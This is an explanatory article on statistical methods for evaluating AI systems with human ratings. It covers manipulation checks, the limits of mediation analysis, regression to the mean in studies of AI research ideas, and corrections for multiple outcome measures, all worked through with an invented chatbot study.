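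The invented team could ask, "Did the chatbot describe the problem before it gave advice?" It should ask this after the twelve ratings, so that the question doesn't draw attention to the restating. If similar numbers of people in both groups say yes, finding no effect on the ratings is weak evidence about the mechanism.

The team should not drop people who give the wrong answer. Those who overlook a restatement may be impatient or careless readers, and dropping them from one group would undo the random assignment. A successful check shows only that people noticed the restating, which they could do without feeling understood, so it does not confirm the mechanism.

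### Why mediation analysis rarely settles the mechanism

Many teams run a mediation analysis instead of adding a condition. This estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. The invented team might choose "felt understood" as the mediator and satisfaction as the outcome. It would first estimate how much restating raises the mediator (0.8 points), then how much higher satisfaction is for each extra point on the mediator among people who read the same reply. The product of these estimates is the indirect effect, the part that supposedly passes through feeling understood.

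Suppose the mechanism is false. People just like the longer reply more, by 0.8 points on average, and their answer to each item is this liking plus some random variation. Feeling understood has no influence on satisfaction. If the two items have the same spread and correlate at 0.6 within each group, satisfaction will still be 0.6 points higher for each extra point on "felt understood". The team will find an indirect effect of

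0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 points

and report that feeling understood explains 60 percent of the 0.8-point gain in satisfaction. With sixty people, a common significance test for indirect effects, the Sobel test, would give p = 0.04.

The analysis fails because the team randomised the replies but not how understood people felt. People who felt more understood also differed in how much they liked the reply, and the regression attributes the effect of liking the reply to feeling understood. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias. The team can see the problem by swapping the two items in the regression. In this example, satisfaction would then "explain" exactly 60 percent of the effect on "felt understood", and the data would not support one order over the other.

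*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers collect data on mechanisms. Those data should not all come from one page of ratings. Researchers can measure the mediator differently or, better, change it directly and see whether the outcome changes too. Changing it can be difficult. Kloft and colleagues tried to raise and lower expectations with positive and negative descriptions of the AI, but people expected it to help either way, which the researchers knew only because they had measured expectations.

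### A third group for the invented study

To test the length explanation, the invented team can recruit 30 more people and show them a third reply. This reply opens with a passage that is as long as the restatement but restates nothing, then gives the same advice. For example, the passage could say that the suggestions are in no particular order and that the user can return to them later.

Suppose "felt understood" averages 4.2 in the advice-only group and 5.0 in the restating group, and the standard deviation is again 1.4. The table shows three possible results for the new group, with 95 percent intervals.

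| Mean with the extra text | Extra text minus advice only | Restating minus extra text | Better supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 0.1 (−0.62 to 0.82) | 0.7 (−0.02 to 1.42) | Restating |
| 4.6 | 0.4 (−0.32 to 1.12) | 0.4 (−0.32 to 1.12) | Neither |
| 4.9 | 0.7 (−0.02 to 1.42) | 0.1 (−0.62 to 0.82) | Length |

In the middle row, the restating reply is rated significantly higher than the advice-only reply (p = 0.03), while the reply with extra text is not (p = 0.27). These two results don't show that restating works and length doesn't, because neither compares the restating reply with the equally long one. That difference is only 0.4 points, also with p = 0.27, and the team would need nearly 200 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of this size. Even in the top row, where the averages look just as the mechanism predicts, the interval includes zero.

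The team still needs the advice-only group. If the reply padded with extra text averaged 3.9, the restating reply would beat it by 1.1 points, but part of that lead would come from the padding annoying people. The team can detect this only by comparing the padded reply with the advice-only one.

This design also does not rule out some rival explanations. For example, a restatement might help by reminding readers what the problem was, which makes the advice easier to follow. The inaccurate restatement from the previous section tests that idea better, since it contains nearly all the same reminders. A study with all four replies would test both rival explanations, but it would need twice as many participants as the original.

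### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

A more demanding way to find out what ratings mean is to check them against later outcomes. Si and colleagues did this for research ideas in two studies.

In the first, 49 researchers in natural language processing each wrote a research proposal within ten days. A system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 rough ideas on each of seven topics, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. Si and colleagues used the system's top-ranked ideas in one condition and, in another, ideas that one of them had picked by hand from its output. 79 experts wrote 298 reviews, scoring the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from.

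The team anticipated several of the alternative explanations above. The human and AI ideas covered the same topics in the same proportions and followed the same template, and a language model rewrote all of them in one style. In a small test, experts trying to tell the two kinds apart were right 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. But the team did not match the proposals for length, and the AI ones averaged 1,186 words while the human ones averaged 902.

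The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on novelty (5.64 against 4.84), and the difference was significant whether the team treated reviews, ideas or reviewers as the observations. They also scored higher on expected effectiveness (5.47 against 5.13), but that difference was not significant. The human ideas may not have been the writers' best, because most writers came up with theirs on the spot, and on average they ranked them around the top 43 percent of their own past ideas.

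In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Each researcher received a random idea within their preferred topics. Forty-three finished, 24 with an AI idea and 19 with a human one. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper about the results. A new group of 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing the source of the ideas.

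The AI ideas fell from their earlier scores by 1.05 points on novelty, 1.76 on excitement and 1.88 on effectiveness, while the human ideas changed by less than 0.1 on each. The overall score fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and 0.63 for the human ideas. The AI ideas ended up below the human ones on all four measures, but the differences were not significant when each idea counted as one observation.

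Poor execution could also have produced the drop, so as a manipulation check the reviewers rated how faithfully each paper followed the original idea. The two groups scored nearly the same, 6.42 for AI ideas and 6.48 for human ones, and their code was equally good. In six AI projects, researchers had used automatic scoring instead of the proposed study with human raters, but excluding these projects did not change the conclusions.

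The written reviews suggest a simpler reason. Before the experiments, reviewers often gave an idea the benefit of the doubt. One wrote: "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." Afterwards, they could see whether the method worked, and they noticed weak baselines and high costs they had overlooked in the proposals.

### How much of the drop is regression to the mean

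Part of the drop would have occurred even if the AI ideas had been as good as they looked. Ratings depend partly on luck, such as getting a generous reviewer. If a group of ideas has unusually high scores, those scores are probably partly due to luck, and new reviewers will on average score the group closer to the average of all such ideas. This is called regression to the mean.

The 24 AI ideas that researchers carried out averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness in the first study, compared with 5.48 for the 49 top-ranked AI ideas and 5.57 for the 49 hand-picked ones. The 19 human ideas they carried out averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all 49 human ideas. The AI ideas that were carried out therefore started with a lead of 1.17 points, compared with about 0.4 among all the ideas.

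An upper limit for this effect follows from assuming that all of these deviations were luck. The AI ideas would then fall by 0.52 points without any change in quality, and the human ideas would rise by 0.27. Together, that is 0.79 of the 1.83 points by which the AI ideas fell further. The same calculation for the other measures, always using the top-ranked AI ideas as the pool, gives these figures:

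| Measure | How much further AI ideas fell | Most that regression could explain | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1.04 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Excitement | 1.84 | 0.63 | 1.21 |
| Effectiveness | 1.83 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| Overall | 1.35 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The true share could well be close to this limit. In the first study, when half of an idea's reviewers placed it in the top or bottom quarter, the other half agreed only 56 percent of the time, with 50 percent expected by chance. Effectiveness scores before execution also hardly predicted scores afterwards. The correlation was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones, though both figures are very uncertain with so few ideas.

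Regression to the mean thus explains up to about half of the overall result, but only about a tenth of the fall in novelty scores. That fall is also puzzling because the researchers had not changed the proposed methods, and trying a method doesn't make it less original. Perhaps the long, polished proposals had made the ideas seem more original than they were. Or disappointing results may have lowered the reviewers' opinion of the ideas' other qualities, including their novelty, in a reverse halo effect.

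The study gives good evidence that the AI ideas lost their early advantage, but much weaker evidence that they were worse than the human ideas. The first result matters more for a team that relies on ratings, because even careful, blinded experts gave scores that were weak predictors of how a project would turn out.

### Results with newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from June 2024 and has long been superseded, so these scores are weak evidence about the ideas of current models. Two studies from 2026 used newer models, but neither had anyone carry out the ideas.

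*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote from literature published up to the end of 2025, with papers that researchers published in 2026. Blinded expert reviewers rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success, which fits the earlier finding that a good write-up can hide a weak plan. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. However, the comparison was harder than in 2024 because it used finished papers instead of ideas from a ten-day task, and the models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

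Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine models the earlier work behind 11,683 published papers and asked for a new idea each time. Between 47 and 64 percent of the models' ideas set out to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12 percent of the human ideas. A language model classified the ideas, after the team had checked it against human judgements on 150 papers, so these figures do not depend on raters' preferences. They also suggest a limit of rating ideas one by one, since a reviewer may find a single proposal to combine two methods original and would need to see many such proposals to notice the pattern.

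## How corrections for many outcome measures work

A better control group removes rival explanations for one rating, but the invented team collected twelve. Suppose that restating the problem has no effect on any of them. Each test then has a 0.95 chance of coming out non-significant, as it should. If the tests are independent, so that the result of one carries no information about the others, these chances multiply. The chance of at least one false positive is

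1 − 0.95¹² = 1 − 0.54 = 0.46

If no real effects exist and the tests are independent, testing seven outcome measures at the 5 percent level, as many as in the study by Cox and colleagues, gives a 30 percent chance of at least one false positive. With 100 tests, the chance is over 99 percent. *Four Years in Review* (Schrum, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2006 study that compared hospital admissions by star sign for more than 200 diseases. People born under Leo were significantly more likely to be admitted with gastrointestinal bleeding, and people born under Sagittarius were significantly more likely to be admitted with a broken upper arm.

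Suppose the invented team gets the p-values in the second column below, and all twelve differences favour the restating reply. The other columns contain corrected p-values, which the team can compare with 0.05 as usual.

| Rating | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Empathy | 0.0044 | 0.053 | 0.048 | 0.026 |
| Comfort | 0.012 | 0.144 | 0.120 | 0.048 |
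| Satisfaction | 0.021 | 0.252 | 0.189 | 0.063 |
| Felt understood | 0.031 | 0.372 | 0.248 | 0.074 |
| Respect | 0.048 | 0.576 | 0.336 | 0.096 |
| Helpfulness | 0.11 | 1 | 0.660 | 0.189 |
| Trust | 0.19 | 1 | 0.950 | 0.285 |
| Wish to use again | 0.34 | 1 | 1 | 0.453 |
| Willingness to follow the advice | 0.47 | 1 | 1 | 0.564 |
| Clarity | 0.66 | 1 | 1 | 0.720 |
| Competence | 0.81 | 1 | 1 | 0.810 |

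Six ratings are significant without correction, one with Bonferroni, two with Holm and three with Benjamini–Hochberg. "Felt understood", the rating the team's hypothesis is about, is significant only without correction.

### Two error rates

The 46 percent above is a familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in a family of tests. A family is a set of tests whose error rate researchers control jointly. This rate matters when a single false positive would do harm, for example if the team would recommend restating as soon as any one rating improved. Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections*, argues that familywise corrections suit only joint claims like this one, where any one significant result is enough, but the calculations here treat the twelve tests as one family.

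The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results that researchers declare significant. The share counts as zero when no result is significant. Controlling this rate suits a search through many measures when the team will retest its findings and can accept a few false positives.

A false discovery rate of 5 percent is an average over many studies and may not hold for the significant results of any one study. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which tests whether language models have consistent preferences, describes it as a guarantee that at most about 5 percent of the significant results are expected to be false, which is easy to misread as applying to each study. If restating has no effect on any outcome, every significant result is false, even in a study that finds three. The false discovery rate can still be 5 percent, because 95 percent of such studies find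 no significant results. In this situation, the false discovery rate equals the familywise error rate.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides alpha by the number of tests. The team's threshold becomes 0.05 / 12 = 0.00417. Only the p-value for warmth is below it, and the one for empathy, 0.0044, is just above. The team can also multiply each p-value by 12, with a maximum of 1, and compare the result with 0.05. The table shows these adjusted p-values.

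The correction works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. If each of twelve tests has a 0.00417 chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is at most 0.05, no matter how the tests depend on each other.

The same reasoning applies to confidence intervals. If the team wants 95 percent confidence that all twelve intervals contain the true differences, each must be a 99.58 percent interval. The interval for "felt understood" then runs from −0.28 to 1.88 points instead of from 0.08 to 1.52.

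For independent tests, Bonferroni is very slightly too strict, and the Šidák correction gives the exact threshold, 1 − 0.95^(1/12) = 0.00427. In *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2025) use a stepwise version and describe it as valid under any dependence. That is not quite right, because if two false positives never occurred together, the error rate would be 12 × 0.00427, or 5.1 percent, just above the intended 5 percent. Both this excess and the gain over Bonferroni are too small to matter in practice.

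Holm's procedure, from 1979, improves on Bonferroni without any extra assumption:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 / 12. If it is no larger, declare it significant.
3. Compare the next with 0.05 / 11, the one after that with 0.05 / 10, and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That result and all the later ones are non-significant.

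In the invented study, warmth passes again. Empathy now has a threshold of 0.05 / 11 = 0.00455 and passes too. Comfort, at 0.012, is above its threshold of 0.05 / 10 = 0.005, so the team must stop there, even if a later p-value would have been below its own threshold.

The thresholds can rise because a false positive is possible only where the null hypothesis is true. Suppose restating affects two ratings and leaves the other ten unchanged. Before its first false positive, the team can have found at most the two real effects, so at least ten tests remain and the threshold is at most 0.05 / 10 = 0.005. The chance that any of the ten unaffected ratings has a p-value this small is at most 10 × 0.005, which is still 5 percent. The same argument works for any number of real effects, so the team does not need to know how many there are.

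Holm's procedure never gives fewer significant results than Bonferroni, and it is no harder to use. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback* (2026), a paper on feedback for program code, applied it with p.adjust, a standard function in the programming language R. But the gain is usually small. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026), 1,798 results were significant before correction, 1,400 with Holm and 1,347 with Bonferroni. One p-value of 0.0025 became 0.39 after correction in a family of 156 tests.

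Even the small gain in power from using Holm's procedure instead of Bonferroni's can change a decision. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), one candidate setting for an evaluation passed Holm's procedure after six other tests had passed, but failed Bonferroni's. The researchers' choice of setting therefore depended on which correction they used.

### Benjamini–Hochberg

Benjamini and Hochberg published their procedure for controlling the false discovery rate in 1995. The team again sorts its p-values, but the thresholds are now 0.05 × 1/12 for the smallest, 0.05 × 2/12 for the second, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. It finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold and declares that result and all the earlier ones significant. Comfort, in third place, has a p-value of 0.012 and a threshold of 0.0125, so it passes. Every later p-value is above its threshold, so three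 results are significant.

If none of the twelve effects were real, the team would expect 12 × 0.012 = 0.144 p-values at or below 0.012. It found three. As a rough estimate, false positives therefore make up at most 0.144 / 3, or 4.8 percent, of the list, which is the adjusted value for comfort. If the team extended its list to all six results below 0.05, the same estimate would be 12 × 0.048 / 6, or 9.6 percent.

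The adjusted value for one rating therefore depends on the results for the others. "Felt understood" has an adjusted value of 0.074 because four other ratings have smaller p-values. If those four had shown no difference, its p-value of 0.031 would be adjusted to 0.29. That figure comes from the list of "felt understood" and respect (12 × 0.048 / 2), because an adjusted value is the lowest estimate for any list that includes the result.

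Researchers can take advantage of this, even unintentionally. Suppose the team adds eight questions whose answers are bound to differ between the groups, such as differently worded versions of "Did the chatbot describe the problem?" There are now 20 tests, "felt understood" is in thirteenth place, and its adjusted value is 0.031 × 20 / 13 = 0.048. It has become significant because of questions unrelated to feeling understood. Holm's procedure does not have this weakness, because it would test the eight extra questions first, find them significant, and then apply the same thresholds as before to the original twelve.

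Researchers can check how many of the extra findings from a less strict correction are real by planting known effects in the data. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) did this for audits of whether language models treat people unequally. Holm's procedure and Bonferroni flagged almost the same cases. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much larger share of the cases it flagged were false.

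The procedure controls the false discovery rate when tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence, but not under every form of dependence. Benjamini and Yekutieli later published a version that works under any form of dependence. For twelve tests, it divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/12 = 3.10. None of the twelve results would pass, not even warmth, so this version can be stricter than Bonferroni.

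The choice of correction would also have mattered for Si and colleagues, who compared AI and human research ideas on five measures. When each idea counted as one observation, the top-ranked AI ideas had Bonferroni-corrected p-values of 0.03 for novelty and 0.08 for excitement. The uncorrected value for excitement, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, is about 0.016, which Bonferroni multiplies by five for the five measures. Holm's procedure would give about 0.06, but Benjamini–Hochberg would give 0.04, so a paper using it could have reported that AI ideas were significantly more exciting as well as more novel.

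### What correlated ratings change

The 46 percent figure applies to independent tests, but a halo effect can make ratings correlate. In the study by Si and colleagues, the average correlation across the ten pairs of measures was 0.41. The correlation with the overall score was 0.85 for excitement and 0.10 for feasibility.

The next table shows what would happen in the invented study if restating had no effect and every pair of ratings had the same correlation within each group. The calculation assumes that the test statistics follow a normal distribution.

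| Correlation | Any false positive, uncorrected | Any false positive, Bonferroni | Average number of uncorrected false positives in studies with any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 4.9% | 1.3 |
| 0.10 | 45% | 4.8% | 1.3 |
| 0.50 | 32% | 3.8% | 1.9 |
| 0.85 | 16% | 1.9% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.4% | 12 |

Weak correlations between outcome measures hardly change the chance of at least one false positive. Strong correlations lower it, because twelve questions that measure much the same thing are in effect fewer than twelve tests, and perfectly correlated questions are in effect a single test.

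*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulates four equally good models answering the same 400 questions, which gives six pairs to compare. At least one pair differed significantly in 19.2 percent of the simulated datasets, compared with the 26.5 percent expected from six independent tests. The Bonferroni correction reduced the 19.2 percent to 4.2 percent.

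However, the average number of false positives is 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 per study whatever the correlation, so correlation only concentrates them in fewer studies. At a correlation of 0.85, a study with any false positive has almost four on average, and a reader may mistake them for four confirmations of the same effect. The number of significant results is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the correlations. If the ratings were independent, six or more significant results out of twelve, as the invented team found, would occur by chance in about one study in 90,000. With correlations of 0.85, this would happen in about 4 percent of studies.

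Bonferroni remains valid when ratings correlate, but it becomes stricter than necessary. If the ratings correlate at 0.85, the team could use a threshold of about 0.013 instead of 0.00417 and still keep the familywise error rate at 5 percent. The unnecessary strictness reduces statistical power. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that Bonferroni roughly doubles the required sample for 40 tests.

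### Resampling

The team can avoid this cost by estimating the dependence from its own data. The best-known method is that of Westfall and Young, from 1993. In the invented study, it works as follows:

1. Keep each person's twelve ratings together, but shuffle the group labels, so that a random 30 of the sixty people count as the restating group.
2. Repeat all twelve tests on the shuffled data and write down the smallest p-value.
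3. Do this several thousand times.
4. The adjusted p-value for warmth is the share of shuffles in which the smallest p-value was 0.002 or less.
5. For empathy, leave warmth out and count how often the smallest of the other eleven p-values was 0.0044 or less. Continue down the list in this way, and never let an adjusted value fall below the one before it.

Shuffling breaks any connection between the reply and the ratings but preserves the correlations between questions, because each person's answers stay together. If two questions are near duplicates, their results rise and fall together in every shuffle, so the second question adds almost nothing to the correction.

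The method assumes that every split of the sixty people was equally likely, which random assignment ensures. It also assumes that the unaffected ratings vary together in the same way whether or not restating changes the others. The shuffles can give slightly wrong results if, for example, restating makes people's ratings vary more without changing the average.

Calculating the exact adjusted p-values for the invented study would require the individual ratings, but the correlations give a range. The adjusted p-value for "felt understood" would be about 0.22 if the ratings were independent and about 0.09 if they all correlated at 0.85. This is the result the team cares about, and it is not significant even with strong correlations.

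### Combining the ratings

The team could also run fewer tests, most simply by combining the twelve ratings into one score. Ackerman and colleagues standardise each measure so that all have the same mean and spread, reverse those where a low value is good, and take the average. The combined score needs only one test and no correction.

For the invented study, that test would give a p-value of about 0.02 if the ratings had an average correlation of 0.5, but about 0.07 if the average were 0.85. Strongly correlated ratings share most of their random variation, so averaging them removes less of it.

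A combined score hides which ratings changed, as Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge. In the study by Si and colleagues, the AI ideas scored 0.80 points higher than the human ones on novelty and 0.27 points lower on feasibility. Averaged over all five measures, the AI ideas scored 0.34 points higher, which would suggest that they were slightly better in general. An average also gives feasibility one fifth of the weight, although feasibility ratings had almost no relation to the reviewers' overall scores. Researchers who combine measures decide how much each one matters, even if they use equal weights.

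The invented team's combined score can show that people liked the restating reply better, but it doesn't specifically test the hypothesised mechanism, which is about feeling understood. The rating for feeling understood is only one twelfth of the score.

Combining fewer measures often makes more sense. Schrum and colleagues recommend at least four items for a complex attitude such as trust, because errors in single answers tend to average out. Researchers commonly check such a scale with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely its items are related, and accept 0.7 or more. But Schrum and colleagues warn that alpha also rises with the number of items. Twelve items with an average correlation of only 0.2 reach an alpha of 0.75, although most pairs would have little in common.

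Factor analysis is a more direct way to check whether items belong together, by finding a small number of underlying dimensions, called factors, that could account for the correlations. The invented team might find one factor behind warmth, empathy, comfort, respect and "felt understood", and another behind helpfulness, competence and clarity. It could then run two tests instead of twelve.

Combining measures into factors hides differences between the measures in each factor. If "felt understood" and warmth become one score, the team can't tell whether people felt understood or merely found the chatbot friendly. Researchers also have to choose the number of factors and decide where to assign items that relate to more than one, and they may prefer the solution that gives the best p-value. The team would be estimating 66 correlations from sixty people, so the factors would be uncertain. Using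 an established scale from earlier research avoids most of these problems.

An omnibus test keeps the ratings separate but uses a single test to check for a difference on any of them. For several ratings in two groups, the usual choice is Hotelling's T², which generalises the t-test and accounts for correlations between the ratings. Mandujano Reyes used an omnibus test for a related purpose, to compare several models on one measure, and its false positive rate in the simulation was 5.2 percent.

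A significant omnibus result does not show which rating differs, and follow-up tests still need correction. Suppose restating has a large effect on warmth and none on the other eleven ratings. The omnibus test will nearly always be significant, correctly. But if the team then tests the other eleven ratings at 0.05 each, it has a 43 percent chance of at least one false positive, assuming the ratings are independent. Mandujano Reyes therefore recommends corrected comparisons after the omnibus test. In an analysis of six real models, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, but only 3 did after Bonferroni or Holm correction.

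### Simulations for small AI evaluations

The largest recent comparison of corrections for small AI evaluations is by Arawjo, who tested eleven approaches on simulated scores. Between 3 and 20 systems answered the same questions, and each correction had to deal with all the pairwise comparisons between them. These are the average results for scores on a 5-point scale:

| Correction | Any false positive when no systems differ | Best system significantly different from all others when a real difference exists |
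|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.9% | 38.2% |
| Holm | 2.9% | 39.4% |
| Shaffer | 2.9% | 40.5% |
| Romano–Wolf | 4.3% | 40.5% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.8% | 40.6% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 3.2% | 44.4% |

Benjamini–Hochberg found the best system most often, but its 3.2 percent chance of a false positive applies only when no systems differ. When some do, it does not control the chance of a false positive among the rest. Resampling came much closer to the permitted 5 percent chance of a false positive than Holm or Bonferroni did, but it found the best system only about one to two percentage points more often.

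The gap in error rates was widest in small samples. With 15 questions, Holm's procedure gave a false positive in only 0.9 percent of datasets and Westfall–Young in 4.1 percent. Holm's rate was so low partly because the underlying test was itself conservative with so few scores.

Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf method, another form of resampling, for 30 or more questions and Shaffer's procedure for fewer. Romano–Wolf can be unreliable for yes-or-no scores when one answer is very rare. Arawjo advises against Westfall–Young because it was slow and its error rate reached 6.9 percent for yes-or-no scores with 50 questions. The slowness matters little for a single study, since one analysis of 5-point scores took about half a second.

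These recommendations do not apply directly to twelve ratings in two groups. Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm's by using logical connections between comparisons. For example, if system A equals B and B equals C, then A must equal C. Warmth and competence have no such logical connection, so for the invented team Shaffer's procedure would be identical to Holm's. The team can reasonably use Holm if it has only the p-values, and Westfall–Young if it has the individual responses and expects the twelve ratings to correlate strongly.

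### How often researchers correct

The closest count of uncorrected testing in rating studies comes from Schrum and colleagues, who reviewed 110 papers with Likert-type data from the 2016 to 2019 conferences on human–robot interaction. On average, 11 percent of the papers tested several items related to one hypothesis without correcting. When they applied a Bonferroni correction to the p-values those papers gave, an average of 40 percent of each paper's results were no longer significant. They point out that Bonferroni is strict and that the papers' conclusions may still be right. The other 89 percent did not necessarily correct their tests, because many papers did not analyse single items in this way.

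*Why Most Published Findings at SIGIR Are (Probably) False*, a blog post about a 2025 conference on search technology, found far fewer corrections in a less formal count of 64 sampled papers. Almost all compared some measure repeatedly, 25 used significance tests, and only two of those 25 (8 percent) corrected for the number of tests. Most such papers score search results automatically, so this is weak evidence about studies with human raters.

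## Which tests should be corrected together

In the invented study, "felt understood" has a p-value of 0.031 when considered alone and 0.248 when adjusted with Holm's procedure in a family of twelve tests. Both calculations are correct. They differ only in which tests they include in the family, and researchers have argued for decades about how to choose them.

### The case against any correction

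The epidemiologist Rothman made the best-known case against corrections in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). Corrections reduce false positives but increase false negatives (missed real effects). They also assume by default that chance explains whatever researchers observe, while scientists assume that nature follows regular laws. Rothman concluded that researchers should pursue leads that may turn out to be wrong. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) calls this the clearest objection to adjusting and notes Rothman's influence as the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*.

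Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, adds that a correction makes the interpretation of one finding depend on how many other tests the researchers ran. The invented team's ratings for "felt understood" would be the same if it had never asked about clarity, but the corrected p-value would be lower. This is a serious problem with correcting across every test in a paper, because a team could make an unwelcome effect non-significant by adding questions. Perneger recommends instead that researchers describe which tests they performed and why.

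The correction also reduces power. If restating truly raises "felt understood" by 0.8 points, the invented study has a power of roughly 0.60 at a threshold of 0.05, but only 0.23 at the Bonferroni threshold for twelve tests. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, replies that any looser threshold makes discoveries easier to claim, and that this is no reason to adopt one. Researchers who want more power should recruit more people. To reach a power of 0.80, the team would need about 49 people in each group without the correction and about 86 with it.

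Procedures such as Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of a false positive for any mixture of real and absent effects. Rothman and Perneger also argued, mistakenly, that corrections concern only the hypothesis that no effect exists anywhere, which hardly anyone believes. The statistician Jelle Goeman (2022) explains the mistake with a comic strip in which scientists test 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne and find one for green. If no colour causes acne, uncorrected tests have a 64 percent chance of at least one false positive. If two colours do cause it, the chance is still 60 percent. Textbooks usually describe the case without any real effects because it is often the worst one.

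Frane argues that choosing a family of tests is partly subjective, like choosing a sample size or alpha, but that researchers can still do it in a principled way. This answers another popular objection, that families are arbitrary because the reasons for correcting across a whole paper would also apply to a whole career. Someone who reads about the restating chatbot wants to know about this study, not the team's earlier work, so the family need not include earlier tests. Treating every test in isolation would be just as extreme as correcting across a career.

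### Three kinds of claim

In *When to adjust alpha during multiple testing*, Rubin (2021) argues that the need for a correction depends on what researchers claim. A claim may require at least one of several tests to succeed, require all of them to succeed, or rest on a single test. Rubin thinks only the first kind needs a correction.

| Claim in the invented study | Tests that must be significant | Threshold according to Rubin | Outcome |
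|---|---|---|---|
| Restating improves at least one of the twelve ratings | Any one of twelve | 0.05 / 12 | Supported: warmth has p = 0.002 |
| Restating improves both "felt understood" and satisfaction | Both | 0.05 each | Supported: p = 0.031 and p = 0.021 |
| Restating makes people feel more understood | "Felt understood" | 0.05 | Supported: p = 0.031 |

Hardly anyone disputes the first two rows. A claim that needs every test to succeed is hard to make by accident. Suppose restating greatly improves satisfaction but has no effect on "felt understood". The team will wrongly claim both effects only if "felt understood" gives a false positive, which happens 5 percent of the time. If neither effect exists, the mistake is even less likely. The problem with such claims is low power. If each test has a power of 60 percent and the results are independent, the chance that both succeed is 36 percent,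 and the chance that all twelve succeed is about 0.2 percent.

The dispute is about the third row. Rubin accepts that twelve tests have a high chance of producing at least one false positive, but the chance of one on "felt understood" remains 5 percent however many other questions the team asks. In a short summary of the 2021 article, Rubin gives the example of a study comparing alcohol use by gender, age and nationality. Nobody wants to know whether at least one of the three is related to alcohol use, so the chance of an error about that question is irrelevant.

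Rubin defends this position again in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) with an analogy. If officials test 20 athletes for drugs and announce one positive result, the other 19 tests do not make that result less accurate. This is true, because a test with a 5 percent false positive rate gives each clean athlete a 5 percent chance of a false accusation, however many others are tested. But officials who test 20 clean athletes have a 64 percent chance of accusing at least one of them, and people who hear only the announcement have good reason to care about that.

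Goeman also finds a logical problem with Rubin's rule. It allows scientists who get p = 0.03 for teal jelly beans to announce that teal ones cause acne, but not that at least one colour does, although the second claim is vaguer and follows from the first. A precise claim should need at least as much evidence as a vaguer one that it implies. Rubin replies that the two claims concern different null hypotheses, each with its own error rate, and that comparing the rates is a mistake, which explains how the rule works but doesn't remove the oddity.

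The disagreement is greatest when researchers hide some of their tests. Rubin imagines a researcher who gets p = 0.061, removes one outlier, gets p = 0.032 and reports only the second result. The philosopher Deborah Mayo would judge the result by everything the researcher did, which for two independent tests gives an error rate of 9.8 percent. Rubin would judge it by the reported test alone, at 5 percent. Counting both analyses, the rate in this example would be only slightly above 5 percent, because they use almost the same 328 people and are far from independent. With twelve different ratings, it could be close to the 46 percent calculated in the previous section. Rubin concedes that hiding null results can bias the broader conclusions people draw, which are mostly what readers of a chatbot study care about.

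Both sides would probably accept a full table of twelve uncorrected results with no headline, where each result bears only on its own small claim. Goeman says that unadjusted testing is defensible only when researchers present significant and non-significant results side by side with equal emphasis. But most papers have an abstract, which has room for only one or two results. If researchers choose those results because they are significant, the family should include every test that could have been chosen instead.

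### Naming one measure in advance

Researchers can avoid most of this dispute by choosing a primary outcome, the measure they name before collecting data as the test of their main hypothesis. Other measures that they planned to report but will not use to decide whether the study succeeded are secondary outcomes, and the rest are exploratory. MPOG (2025), a medical research group, suggests choosing a primary outcome or a single global measure rather than adjusting p-values. Frane, who defends corrections, doubts that any competent statistician would adjust the main test for a set of descriptive follow-up tests.

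The invented team's result therefore depends on what the team had decided before it saw the ratings, and no analysis of the ratings can recover that.

| Before collecting data, the team named | Test for "felt understood" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Felt understood" as its only primary outcome | 0.031 against 0.05 | Significant |
| "Felt understood" and satisfaction, either of which would count as success | Bonferroni: 0.031 against 0.025 | Not significant |
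| The same two | Holm: satisfaction passes at 0.025, then 0.031 against 0.05 | Significant |
| Nothing | Holm with twelve tests: 0.248 after adjustment | Not significant |

A reader who has no record of which question the team chose should assume the last row applies. The team's mechanism is about feeling understood, which makes "felt understood" look like the obvious choice, but the mechanism also predicts higher ratings on the other questions. If only warmth had improved, the team could have argued that feeling understood shows up as warmth.

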